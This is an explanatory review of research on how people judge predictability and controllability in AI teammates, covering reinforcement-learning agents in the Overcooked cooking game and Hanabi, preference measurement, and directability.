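# Control and predictability in AI partners: what people prefer, and how they steer reinforcement-learning agents

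## Shared tasks, learned partners and how preferences are measured

Human-AI teaming is the study of people and software agents that work on the same task, each acting independently. Researchers usually judge such a team by its results, such as points scored, meals served or errors avoided. The human member also cares about predictability, which is how well a person can foresee the partner's next actions, and controllability, which is how far a person can set the partner's behaviour and see it follow the setting. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) studied both with a cooking game in which participants made soup beside an agent. In some rounds, participants could set the agent's behaviour, which was made possible by a training method called Behavior Shaping. Much of the evidence on these questions comes from small cooperative games like this one, with agents that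 learned to play by trial and error.

### How an agent learns a shared task

The trial and error has a name, reinforcement learning. At each time step the agent receives an observation (where both cooks stand, what is in the pot), picks an action (move left) and gets a reward, a number that the designer attaches to certain events. The rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes is its policy. In practice the policy is a neural network that gives each possible action a probability, and training adjusts the network so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise is the expected value of

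r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 20 that lies a hundred steps away counts for about 7.

A second agent complicates this because the reward for an action then depends on what both agents do. In the games relevant here, both players receive the same reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) uses two small games to show how this differs from competition. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the opponent's best reply and expects 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a branch worth 8 points if both players choose well, but the human makes a mistake and the team gets 1, the worst possible result. Wrongly assuming that the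 human will play flawlessly therefore doesn't hurt the agent's score in competition, but can lose a team most of the points it could have earned.

### Self-play, and what happens with strangers

This kind of learning takes more practice than any human partner can supply. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained each agent for a billion time steps, which would take more than six years of nonstop play at the speed of their games with people. Designers therefore commonly use self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself.

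Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess, Go and poker. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a toy game to show how it goes wrong when the players have to cooperate. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise they score nothing. A self-play agent trains with a copy of itself, so the pair can settle on one of the nine and score 1 point every time, and it has no reason to pull the tenth. But which of the nine it settles on is an accident of training, so two agents from separate training runs match only about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. They would have scored 0.9 by both pulling the tenth lever.

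Self-play looks for the pair of policies π¹ and π² with the highest joint return J(π¹, π²). Hu and colleagues propose other-play, which maximises the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping one 1-point lever for another. A private convention of pulling a particular 1-point lever no longer guarantees a match after relabelling, so the agent learns to pull the 0.9-point lever.

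The self-play agents fail here at zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a partner they did not train with. Hu and colleagues reserve the term for cases where both partners have prepared to work with unfamiliar partners, while researchers who study human partners use it more loosely for any new partner.

Their larger test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game that Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, had put forward as a benchmark for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the players together try to build one rising stack per colour, for at most 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On a turn a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. A hint uses up one of eight shared tokens, a discard wins one back, and the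 third misplayed card ends the game. The tokens never stretch to describing every card, so good players read more into a hint than it literally states, and the whole team has to read it the same way. (Later experiments on what people like in a partner use the game too.)

Agents that learn by self-play develop private conventions for reading each other's moves. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves but only 2.52 when paired with each other. One agent used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while another responded to the same hint by playing its second card. Other-play raised the average for mixed pairs to 15.32. Twenty people from a board-game club then played one game with each of two bots, averaging 15.75 points with the best other-play bot and 9.15 with a self-play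 bot. That self-play bot could score 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed (the arbitrary starting point of training), so a bot that plays well with similarly trained agents may still play poorly with people.

### The kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a commercial video game, to study coordination with people. Two cooks share a grid, and at each time step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. To make a soup, the pair put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving point. Both players then receive a reward of 20, regardless of who did the work. To speed up training, Carroll and colleagues also gave the agents small rewards for intermediate steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, and gradually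 removed these rewards during training. In later versions, players cook tomatoes (Strouse and colleagues) or earn 1 point per soup (McDonald and Gonzalez).

The five standard layouts put quite different demands on the pair.

| Layout | The kitchen | What the pair must work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cramped Room | One small room for both cooks | How to move without blocking each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | A room each: one has the ingredients beside the pots and the serving point far off, the other the reverse | Who should fill pots and who should deliver |
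| Coordination Ring | A loop | Whether both go clockwise or both anticlockwise |
| Forced Coordination | A room each: ingredients and dishes in one, pots and serving point in the other | How to pass supplies across, since neither player can finish a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a counter | Whether to carry onions all the way round or, faster, hand them over the counter |

In Carroll and colleagues' study, sixty people each played all five layouts with one of three agents. One agent had trained through self-play, one in a small population of agents that trained together, and one with a model of human play built from recordings of people. The agent trained with the human model earned significantly more than either of the others. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents used only the top pot and stood waiting for a soup there while the person was filling the bottom one.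 In Coordination Ring, they stuck to one direction and kept colliding with the person until the person gave way.

The gap between the agents was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues guess that people learned the agents' habits and worked around them. If so, people can adapt a good deal to an agent without the score showing it. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) report a similar result in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, where 23 people each played 20 rounds of Cramped Room with a self-play agent. The team's score did not change significantly over the rounds, even though the people made a growing share of the deliveries. This illustrates the point clearly, but McDonald and Gonzalez present it as a demonstration of their software, so it should not carry much weight.

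### Practice with a varied population

In 2021, Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play, a method based on the idea that an agent might do better if it trained with partners other than itself. They first trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random seed, and kept three versions of each: untrained, half-trained (at half its final reward) and fully trained. Different seeds lead to different conventions, and the unfinished versions stand in for less skilled partners. The researchers then froze all of these versions and trained a new agent with partners drawn from them, so the new agent had to do all the adapting.

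The untrained and half-trained versions in the pool of partners mattered most. Paired with a software model of human play, the finished agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game. Without those versions in the pool, the figure fell to 4.7, but a pool of only four agents and their earlier versions still gave 8.4.

In the human evaluation, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a series of partners in shuffled order. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 for each comparison), and participants also preferred it to every other agent. The evidence for the preferences is weaker than for the scores, because the preference over the agent trained with a model of human play was only just significant (p = 0.047).

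The comments participants wrote afterwards are perhaps more telling. Several are about fitting in with a partner rather than how many soups it made. One participant complained of partners who "were chaotic and I could not find a way to adapt to them". Another noticed that some partners moved around them while others stayed stuck until the participant stepped aside. The same person liked it when a partner picked a role and kept to it, because that left the other role free. A slower player wanted to hand over tomatoes and found this hard when the partner just worked on its own. Strouse and colleagues print only a sample of comments and do not match them to agents, so we can't tell how common each complaint was.

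Fictitious Co-Play is now an old method, and its successors vary more than just the training partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) trained agents across changing kitchen layouts and tested them with a software stand-in for the human. This kind of test produces a score but can't show what people think the agent is like to work with.

### Asking people which partner they prefer

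A subjective preference is what a person reports or chooses about a partner, as distinct from the team's score. The simplest way to measure it is to ask for a rating after each round. In their 2025 experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez asked participants how far they agreed, on a 21-step scale, that the partner was enjoyable to work with, predictable, and effective as a teammate. Ratings can separate these qualities, so a partner can be rated both predictable and dull. But people use scales differently, and one person's 15 may be another's 10, so the analysis has to account for each participant's baseline.

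Asking people to choose between two partners avoids that problem. In an earlier experiment of the same study, participants played for 45 seconds with each of two agents in the same kitchen, then named the one they preferred. Strouse and colleagues also asked for a preference after every second game, but used a five-point scale to measure how strong it was. Neither method shows whether the person would have been happier without a partner.

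Ratings and comparisons have no consequences for the participants who give them. Letting participants choose a partner for another round means their answer affects what happens next. McDonald and Gonzalez had participants play nine rounds in a kitchen, three with each of three kinds of partner, and then pick the kind they wanted for a tenth. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (2022), participants played a two-player game called Coins and then chose between another round with the same agent and a round alone, so the study also tested whether they preferred the agent to no partner. The agent's perceived warmth and competence predicted that choice better than objective performance did.

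Pairwise choices need one more step before they can rank several partners at once. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each partner i a positive strength sᵢ, and sets the probability that a person prefers i to j at

P(i over j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ).

Suppose people pick partner A over B in 75% of comparisons, and B over C in 60%. Then A's strength is 3 times B's, and B's is 1.5 times C's, so A's is 4.5 times C's. The model predicts that people would pick A over C in 4.5/5.5, or about 82%, of comparisons, even if nobody had compared those two directly. It assumes that a single scale underlies all the choices, so no set of strengths would fit if people preferred C to A.

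### Why the score has to come in

People like doing well, and in these experiments they are usually paid for it. Participants in the study by Strouse and colleagues earned 10 cents per soup, so a partner that helped them make more soup also earned them more money. Their average bonus was $6.74, more than the base pay of $4.00. When the same agent scores highest and is preferred, as the Fictitious Co-Play agent was, the preference alone cannot show that people liked anything about it beyond the money it helped them earn.

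In one comparison from that study, participants preferred the agent trained with a model of human play to an agent from a jointly trained population (p = 0.003), although the two did not differ significantly in soups delivered. This suggests that the preference was about something other than output. It does not quite prove it, because the study may have missed a small difference in output, and because participants judged the two games they had just played rather than each agent's average performance.

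A better approach is to include the score in the statistical model. In the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is ln s_A − ln s_B, and a researcher can add a term for the difference in score. In the earlier example, people chose A 75% of the time, which is a log-odds of 1.10. If the team made one more soup with A than with B, and each extra soup adds 0.70 to the log-odds, the remaining 0.40 reflects everything else about A. At equal scores, people would choose A about 60% of the time. McDonald and Gonzalez adjust for score in the tenth-round choice with a regression that extends this model to three options. They also include the score in their models of the ratings, where it belongs because each extra soup went with a rise of 1.23 steps, out of 21, in how enjoyable people found the partner.

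If people score more because they can predict or direct their partner, holding the score fixed removes part of the benefit under study. The adjusted preference then understates how strongly they would favor that partner in an actual choice. It measures only which of two equally productive partners they like better.

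## Predictability: what it is and whether people want it

People who call a partner predictable may mean that they know what it will do next, that they can tell what it is trying to do, or that it always does the same thing. A questionnaire item such as "the partner was predictable" doesn't distinguish between these meanings. Separating them helps because studies that seem to disagree about predictability have often measured different things.

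### What the word covers

Predictability, in the strict sense, means that a person can foresee the partner's next actions. A researcher could measure it by pausing the game, asking what the partner will do next and counting the right answers. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, use the term interpredictability for the mutual version, in which team members accurately anticipate one another. They take the term from joint activity theory, an account of how people coordinate on interdependent tasks, in which interpredictability depends on the knowledge and assumptions that the partners share.

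Understanding a partner's intention is different from predicting its actions. If a cook picks up an onion and there is only one pot, you know where the onion is going, but you may not know which way round the counter the cook will walk, so you can still collide. If a cook circles the kitchen clockwise all day, you can predict every step without knowing why. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), call behaviour legible if it expresses the agent's intent and predictable if it matches the person's expectations. They borrow the distinction from work on robot motion by Anca Dragan and colleagues, who argue that the two can conflict and that legibility matters more in close collaboration.

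Repetitiveness is a property of the behaviour alone, so a researcher can calculate it from a log of the game. Perceived predictability is a person's own rating of how well they can predict their partner's behaviour, and that rating can be wrong.

### Varied behaviour can be easy to foresee

The usual measure of how varied an agent's actions are is entropy. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), the entropy in bits is

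H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If a kitchen agent fetches onions, fetches dishes, waits, and delivers soups equally often, each action has probability ¼. Since log₂ ¼ is −2, the entropy of its actions is H(A) = 4 × ¼ × 2 = 2 bits, the highest possible for four actions.

But suppose this agent follows a rule. It fetches an onion when the pot has room, fetches a dish when the pot is full and its hands are empty, waits when it holds a dish and the soup isn't ready, and delivers when it holds a soup. If these four situations come up equally often, the entropy of its actions is still 2 bits. Yet anyone who knows the rule and looks at the kitchen can name the next action every time. Conditional entropy captures this. It is the uncertainty that remains once the situation s is known, averaged over all situations:

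H(A | S) = Σ p(s) H(A | S = s).

In each situation one action has probability 1, which leaves no uncertainty, so H(A | S) = 0 bits.

| Agent | Entropy of its actions | Entropy once the situation is known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always fetches onions | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Follows the rule | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Follows the rule 90% of the time, otherwise picks one of the other three actions at random | 2 bits | 0.63 bits |
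| Always picks one of the four actions at random | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The last three agents have the same action entropy, although the random one would be a very poor partner and the rule-follower quite a good one.

The figure of 0 bits for the rule-follower applies only to a person who has learned the rule. Until then, the agent might as well be random to them. Learning a partner's rule can be hard, even with plenty of examples. Kantack (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, fitted a Hanabi agent to 376 of Kantack's own decisions in the game. The closest version chose the same move as Kantack in only 64.2% of the situations it had been fitted to.

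To predict an agent, a person also has to see what it is reacting to. Both cooks in Overcooked see the whole kitchen, but Hanabi players can't see their own cards. Even if your partner follows a fixed rule, such as pointing out any card of yours that you can play now, you can't foresee the hint, because it depends on cards hidden from you. If you could foresee it in full, you would learn nothing about your hand from it. Good play in Hanabi therefore involves some uncertainty about the partner's next move.

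### How well people predict an AI, and how well they think they do

In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested people's predictions directly with lunar lander, a video game in which the player fires a spaceship's engines to set it down between two flags. The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds themselves, and on average only 10.5% of their landings succeeded. They then watched recordings of 20 landings by a reinforcement-learning agent and 20 by a trained human operator. Each recording stopped between halfway and three-quarters of the way through, and the participant guessed whether the landing would succeed. The researchers chose the recordings so that the agent and the human succeeded equally often.

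The table gives the percentage of correct guesses. The experiment had two conditions, and participants were told who was flying in only one of them.

| | AI, successful landings | Human, successful landings | AI, failed landings | Human, failed landings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants knew who was flying | 61.6 | 69.8 | 54.2 | 65.9 |
| Participants did not know | 58.6 | 65.6 | 57.5 | 66.2 |

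People were about 9 percentage points better at predicting the human than the agent. The gap appeared even when they didn't know who was flying, so prejudice about machines can't explain it. Kandul and colleagues attribute it to flying style. Human pilots tend to steady the ship above the landing pad and then descend, whereas the agent tended to land outside the flags and slide along the ground to the middle.

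Participants correctly predicted the outcome of the AI's landings about 59% of the time. Kandul and colleagues point out that this is better than a coin toss, but answering "success" every time would have done about as well, since 60% of the recorded landings succeeded. Participants could not know the success rate in advance and got no feedback along the way, but watching more than half of each flight evidently helped them very little.

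They also failed to notice the difference, so perceived predictability was a poor guide to actual predictability in this study. When asked how many of their 20 guesses in each set were right, they gave about the same number for the AI and the human. Their estimate was close to the truth for the AI and a little too low for the human. Participants who had landed more often in their own practice rounds were more confident, by about 2 percentage points for every 10 points of landing success, but they were no more accurate.

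This result supports only limited conclusions. Participants guessed the outcome of a flight rather than the pilot's next action, and you could guess outcomes fairly well just by knowing how often a pilot succeeds. They also saw only one AI and one human pilot, and an eccentric human might have been just as hard to predict as the AI. Finally, they only watched, whereas someone who works beside an agent sees how each of its actions turns out and can learn from it.

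### Agents that behave like people

If agents are hard to predict because their style is unfamiliar, one remedy is to make them behave more like people. *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies in Human-Agent Teaming* (bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent that vary in how humanlike they are. Each of the 62 participants worked with one agent in a first-person game, where the pair had to herd three to five animals into a circle. The animals move away when a herder comes near, so the main decision is which animal to go after.

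All three agents moved in the same way and differed only in how they chose an animal:

- The heuristic agent used rules taken from earlier observations of human players. It went for the animal at the smallest angle from its own position, as seen from the circle, and when two animals were nearly in line it started with the farther one.
- The self-play agent learned by reinforcement learning.
- The human-sensitive agent learned in the same way but with the heuristic agent as its partner, as a stand-in for a person.

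The researchers then compared each agent's choices and paths with those of pairs of people in the same game. The heuristic agent matched people most closely and the self-play agent least. The differences in choices were small. With five animals, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the heuristic agent scored 0.060 higher than the self-play agent and 0.029 higher than the human-sensitive one. For paths, the gaps were 0.118 and 0.069.

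As expected, rules copied from people produced the most human-like choices. The more useful finding is that a learned agent became more human-like when it practised with even a crude imitation of a person. But the study measured only similarity to people. Participants did not rate how predictable their partner was or whether they liked it, and their own behaviour hardly depended on which agent they had. The inference that people can easily predict a human-like agent rests on results like those of Kandul and colleagues, and showing that people find such an agent pleasant to work with would require a different kind of evidence.

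### A rule-based partner against a learned one

Most of that evidence comes from Hanabi. In 2021, Siu and colleagues had 29 people play three games with each of two agents, without telling them which was which. SmartBot follows handwritten rules based on common human conventions. The second agent learned through other-play, the training method Hu and colleagues designed to stop agents from forming private conventions. The researchers expected people to do better with the learned agent and like it more.

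The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), but in direct comparisons participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, said they understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and judged it the better and more reliable player. The only question without a clear winner was which agent demanded more mental effort. Some participants explained that the learned agent took little effort because they had given up on it. One of them complained, after the agent had ignored several hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

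Three participants reached 24 points out of 25 in a game with the learned agent, the best score anyone had with it. All three scored far more in total with it than with SmartBot (57 against 28, 68 against 48, and 70 against 35), yet they all chose the most extreme answer on the scale in favour of SmartBot. These three, at least, can't have preferred SmartBot because they scored better with it.

The study can't really establish whether this was a preference for predictability. For the two items they labelled "predictability", the researchers asked whether the agent was a reliable teammate and which agent was more reliable. Reliability is different from predictability, since a colleague who always gets the job done in some unexpected way is reliable but hard to predict. The answers about understanding the agent's intentions are clearer, and they concern legibility.

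On several questions, including those about teamwork and comfort, the 19 experienced players rated the learned agent much lower than SmartBot, while the 10 less experienced players rated the two about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, and that a partner who plays strangely makes this knowledge useless. In support, they note that experienced players scored significantly higher only with SmartBot. But the correlations between experience and score were similar (0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with the learned agent), so the explanation is plausible but not established.

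Results like these made it easy to conclude that people dislike learned agents. Kantack wrote in 2021 that people still regarded rule-based agents as better teammates. Attig and colleagues designed a Hanabi study in which 94 students each played with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent, and they expected the learned agent to seem the least predictable and get the lowest ratings. But their learned agent had trained only with the rule-based agent, and agents trained with a single partner usually play poorly with anyone else. A low rating for it would be better evidence about that kind of training than about learning in general.

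### Learned partners that people liked

A larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), went against that conclusion. Its 241 participants each played eight games, four with each of two agents drawn from a pool of eight. Three of the eight agents were versions of one trained by off-belief learning. The basic version acts only on what the game itself reveals about the cards and doesn't read private meaning into its partner's moves. Each more advanced version assumes its partner plays like the version before it.

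These learned agents received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, above the rule-based ones, so people do not dislike learned agents as such. Two other learned agents got low ratings, one of them a version of the other-play agent from 2021. The ratings seem to depend on what the agent has learned to do. People may well have got on with the off-belief agents because hints that mean just what they state give a stranger less to decipher, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

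The experiment also didn't replicate the clear preference for SmartBot, which got ratings comparable to the other-play agent's. One possible reason is that the participants had less experience with Hanabi. Most of the players in 2021 were experienced, whereas only 93 of the 241 in the later study rated their familiarity with the game at 4 or more out of 7. The less experienced players in 2021 had also rated the two agents about the same.

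Siu and colleagues then looked for features of an agent that go with a high teamwork rating. One of the eight agents made random moves, which distorts many of the comparisons. With that agent excluded, the rating had a correlation of 0.20 with the score that the person and the agent achieved together, so the score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings (0.20 squared). This is remarkably little for a game in which the players share a single goal and can't talk to each other.

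Plainly bad moves, such as discarding a card that the hints have already shown to be playable, seem to have hurt more. In the researchers' analysis, a rise of one percentage point in how often an agent made this kind of discard went with a drop of 9 points in the teamwork rating, about a quarter of the scale. But no agent except the random one did this on more than about 0.5% of its turns, so a full percentage point lies outside the range that the researchers observed. Siu and colleagues also write that the bad moves cause the drop, but the agents differ in many other ways, so a correlation can't establish that.

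Better evidence comes from a button that participants could press whenever their partner's move looked questionable. In 43% of the presses that followed a card play, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card was unplayable. People were evidently good at spotting these moves. Such a move violates expectations about what any sensible partner would do, so it is a failure of predictability as well as skill, and it's hard to say which failure people mind more.

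### Do people like repetitive partners?

Ratings rose with the entropy of the agent's actions, which suggests that people didn't want partners who do the same thing over and over. Excluding the random agent, the correlation between the teamwork rating and entropy was 0.30, higher than the correlation with the score.

This doesn't mean people enjoy being surprised. Siu and colleagues calculated entropy over the 20 possible moves without regard to the state of the game, so their measure can't distinguish an agent that responds sensibly to the game from one that moves at random. The random agent had the highest entropy and the lowest rating, and including it removes the correlation (−0.09, not significant). They suggest reading entropy as a measure of diversity. They also found that agents whose moves depended more on the state of the game tended to get higher ratings, which fits the rule-following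 cook better than the random one.

The correlation is also weaker evidence than the number of participants suggests. Entropy has one value per agent, so without the random agent the result rests on seven agents, three of which are versions of the same one. These three had the highest entropy and were among the best liked, but people may have liked them for other traits they share. None of the seven was repetitive, either. Their entropies are equivalent to choosing evenly among 13 to 17 of the 20 moves, so the study only compares varied partners with slightly more varied ones.

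The teamwork rating is also hard to interpret because it adds up the answers to six questions: whether the teamwork was good, whether the person understood the bot's intentions, whether the bot understood theirs, whether they trusted it, whether it was predictable, and whether the team would do well in future. Since perceived predictability is part of the rating, any correlation between the two would partly reflect that overlap. For the same reason, the result for entropy does not show that people preferred partners they found less predictable. The total does not distinguish between people finding the more varied agents more predictable and people finding them less predictable but rating them high enough on the other five questions to make up for it.

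How much variety people want probably depends on the task. In Hanabi, a partner who discarded on every turn would be perfectly predictable but useless. Siu and colleagues expect that in other settings, such as manufacturing, a person might want a teammate who repeats one action exactly. The cooking game is somewhere in between. In Forced Coordination, where one cook can only pass supplies to the other, a partner who keeps passing onions may be welcome until the soup is ready and someone needs a dish.

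## Control, and how it differs from authority, delegation and adaptation

Players in the standard cooking game have no way to ask their partner for anything. If the partner keeps passing onions when a player needs a dish, the player can only try to predict what the partner will do and work around it. Control over the partner would make this unnecessary. But people may want control for quite different reasons, and they often confuse it with other arrangements, such as having the final say (authority) or leaving the job to someone else (delegation).

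### Directability

An older name for control is directability. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, define it as the capacity to deliberately assess and modify what other team members do as conditions and priorities change. They count both directability and mutual predictability among the basic requirements of joint activity, and want directability to be mutual too, so that each member can influence the others.

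Three years earlier, Myers and Morley (2001), in *Human Directability of Agents*, had proposed a framework that lets a human supervisor influence agents while they work. A companion paper, *Directing Agent Communities* (2001), applies it to a simulated hurricane in Central America, where trucks and helicopters survey the damage and help in emergencies. Each vehicle has its own agent, which decides whether to respond to an event, which plan to use, and how to fill in the details of the plan, such as the location of a base. The supervisor can guide these decisions in two ways:

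- A strategy preference tells the agents how to go about a task. For example, they should contact aid organisations before sending vehicles to the towns on the west coast, or keep two helicopters in reserve for evacuations.
- A permission or consultation requirement tells them when to stop and ask. For example, they need approval to abandon a survey with a priority above 3, and they must consult the supervisor about where to put a base.

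Myers and Morley treat strategy preferences and permission requirements as forms of directability, but only a strategy preference is control in the sense of setting the partner's behaviour and having it obey. It changes what the agent does when unsupervised, whereas a permission requirement leaves the agent's own choice unchanged and lets the supervisor veto it. A person might set the partner's behaviour through a few settings or by editing its rules directly, as in experiments where people rewrite a partner's decision tree.

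Under this definition, a slider that doesn't affect the agent's behaviour gives no control, and neither does a partner that happens to behave as you like. You can test for control by changing the setting and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. How much control people feel they have is a separate question, since a person may feel in charge of a partner that barely responds to them. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025), a review of 134 papers on creative work with AI, uses "agency" for initiating actions and the experience of directing their outcome, and "control" for the concrete means of carrying them out.

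### Authority, delegation, doing the work and adaptation

The cooking game shows how control differs from its neighbours.

| | In the kitchen | What the person decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | You set the partner to leave deliveries to you, and it does | How the partner behaves |
| Final authority | The partner asks before each delivery, and you can refuse | Whether a particular action goes ahead |
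| Doing the work | You deliver every soup yourself | Your own actions |
| Delegation | You leave deliveries to the partner and don't say how to make them | Who does the task |
| Adaptation | The partner detects that you usually deliver, and leaves it to you | Nothing about the partner |

Control and adaptation can produce the same behaviour, but that behaviour depends on different things. In the notation of reinforcement learning, a controllable partner chooses action a with probability π(a | s, w), where s is the situation and w is the person's setting. An adaptive partner uses π(a | s, h), where h is the record of how the two have played so far. A person can influence an adaptive partner too, for instance by rushing to deliver every soup, but this takes time and they can't be sure how the agent will respond. Klein and colleagues warn that adaptation can backfire for this reason. As a system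 adjusts more to its operator's working style, it may become less predictable, and the operator may be more reluctant to adjust in return.

People seem to distinguish between at least some of these arrangements. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults to imagine giving everyday tasks to an AI agent, such as booking travel or helping them cope with distress. Each person judged nine tasks. Separate questions covered execution (how much of the task the AI should do), involvement (how much the person and the AI would need to collaborate) and leadership (how far the AI should take the lead if they worked together).

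People who wanted the AI to lead more also wanted it to do more. After adjustment for trust and other factors, each extra point on the five-point leadership scale was associated with 0.20 more points on the execution scale, which ran from 0 to 4. Involvement had almost no association with execution (0.01 points), so someone who wants the AI to do most of a task may still expect to be involved. But the evidence on involvement is weak, because participants rated how much collaboration the task would need to succeed, and people may think a task needs their help without wanting to give it.

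The survey had no separate rating for authority, so Wheeler and colleagues draw their conclusions about it from written answers. One participant, for example, wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". They describe this as a recurring preference for "bounded autonomy". But only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked for review, approval or the final decision, whereas 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task. Some of the other participants may have assumed they would have a veto, since the question did not mention one. The survey therefore shows that people can separate authority from execution, but not how many care about keeping authority.

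### A robot that its user programs

A robot that you program yourself and then leave to work alone is a good test of these distinctions, because you control its behaviour but neither do the work nor approve each step. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) described four household robots to 21 people and asked how much sense of agency each would give them, meaning a feeling of control over their actions and the consequences. The table shows the sense of agency that the researchers' regression predicts for each robot, assuming the person has expressed no particular trust in outsiders.

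| Robot | Who determines its behaviour | Predicted sense of agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user steers it by remote control | The user, moment by moment | 3.4 |
| It learns from the user's demonstrations, then acts alone | The user, in advance | 2.5 |
| It acts alone as the manufacturer programmed it | The manufacturer | 1.5 |
| A hired operator steers it by remote control | The operator | 1.4 |

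The robot run by a hired operator doesn't act autonomously at all, yet it gives its owner as little sense of agency as the fully autonomous one. People apparently mind losing control to somebody else more than they mind a machine acting by itself. For a person who trusts the operator, the prediction rises substantially, to 2.6.

Yang and colleagues conclude that a robot programmed by its user largely preserves the sense of agency. "Largely" seems too strong, because the programmed robot's score of 2.5 is only about halfway between the scores for steering the robot yourself and leaving everything to the manufacturer. Participants were also told that they could take over the programmed robot with a controller whenever they were dissatisfied, so they were rating control and final authority together, and either could have raised the score. The score also partly reflects predictability, because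 one of the six questions behind it was about how predictable the outcomes were.

Participants also ranked the robots for particular tasks. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they preferred the two robots that act alone. For feeding the dog or playing board games with an ill mother, they most often gave first place to the robot they would steer themselves, but disagreed about second place. For fetching medication or making a snack for a child with allergies, they overwhelmingly chose to steer the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous robot last. People seem to find instructions given in advance sufficient when a mistake would matter little, but want to steer the robot themselves when a mistake could hurt someone.

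That doesn't necessarily mean they enjoy being at the controls. Some participants ranked the robot they would steer lower because they doubted they could steer it well, which suggests they were thinking about results. The participants were young, mostly women, and recruited at one American university, and they judged robots they had never used. The study gives a plausible picture of how people reason about control, but it can't show how they would feel after a month with such a robot.

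### Three reasons to value control

The simplest reason to want control is to get a partner that suits you better. This is the instrumental account, which Myers and Morley rely on. They assume their agents can do every task unaided, but expect supervisors to improve the results because few agents have a supervisor's experience and breadth of knowledge.

The informational account holds that control is valuable because it lets you know what the partner will do. If you set the partner to leave deliveries to you, you know it won't be standing in front of the serving point. Klein and colleagues similarly argue that rules limiting an agent's behaviour make the agent more predictable in whatever the rules cover.

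The third account is that people may value choosing intrinsically, even if it brings them neither a better partner nor new information.

These accounts are hard to tell apart in ordinary use because a person who sets a partner's behaviour gets all three benefits at once. One way to separate them would be to give people a partner with the settings they would have chosen, but without letting them choose.

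| Account | The person sees the settings but cannot change them | The person does not see the settings | Somebody else would choose better settings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instrumental | As good as control | As good as control | The person lets them choose |
| Informational | As good as control | Worse | The person lets them choose, if they reveal the choice |
| Intrinsic | Worse | Worse | The person gives up the choice only if the gain is large enough |

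McDonald and Gonzalez come close to this design by comparing controllable, fixed and hidden partners. But their fixed partners did not necessarily have the settings a participant would have picked, so participants could still have preferred the controllable partner for instrumental reasons.

Enjoying the work is another motive, and it is easy to mistake for valuing control for its own sake. A person who loves cooking may want to do the cooking without caring how a partner washes up. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted the AI to do less. The effect was small. Each extra point of worry lowered the desired amount of automation by 0.08 points, whereas each extra point of trust in the AI raised it by 0.47.

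### A small say in an algorithm's forecasts

The best-known experiments on giving people a little control over a machine involve forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to predict how well students had done on a standardised test, and paid them more for accurate forecasts. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was imperfect.

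In one experiment, 47% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, about 70% chose it. The share was also about 70% when the limit was 5 points or 2 points.

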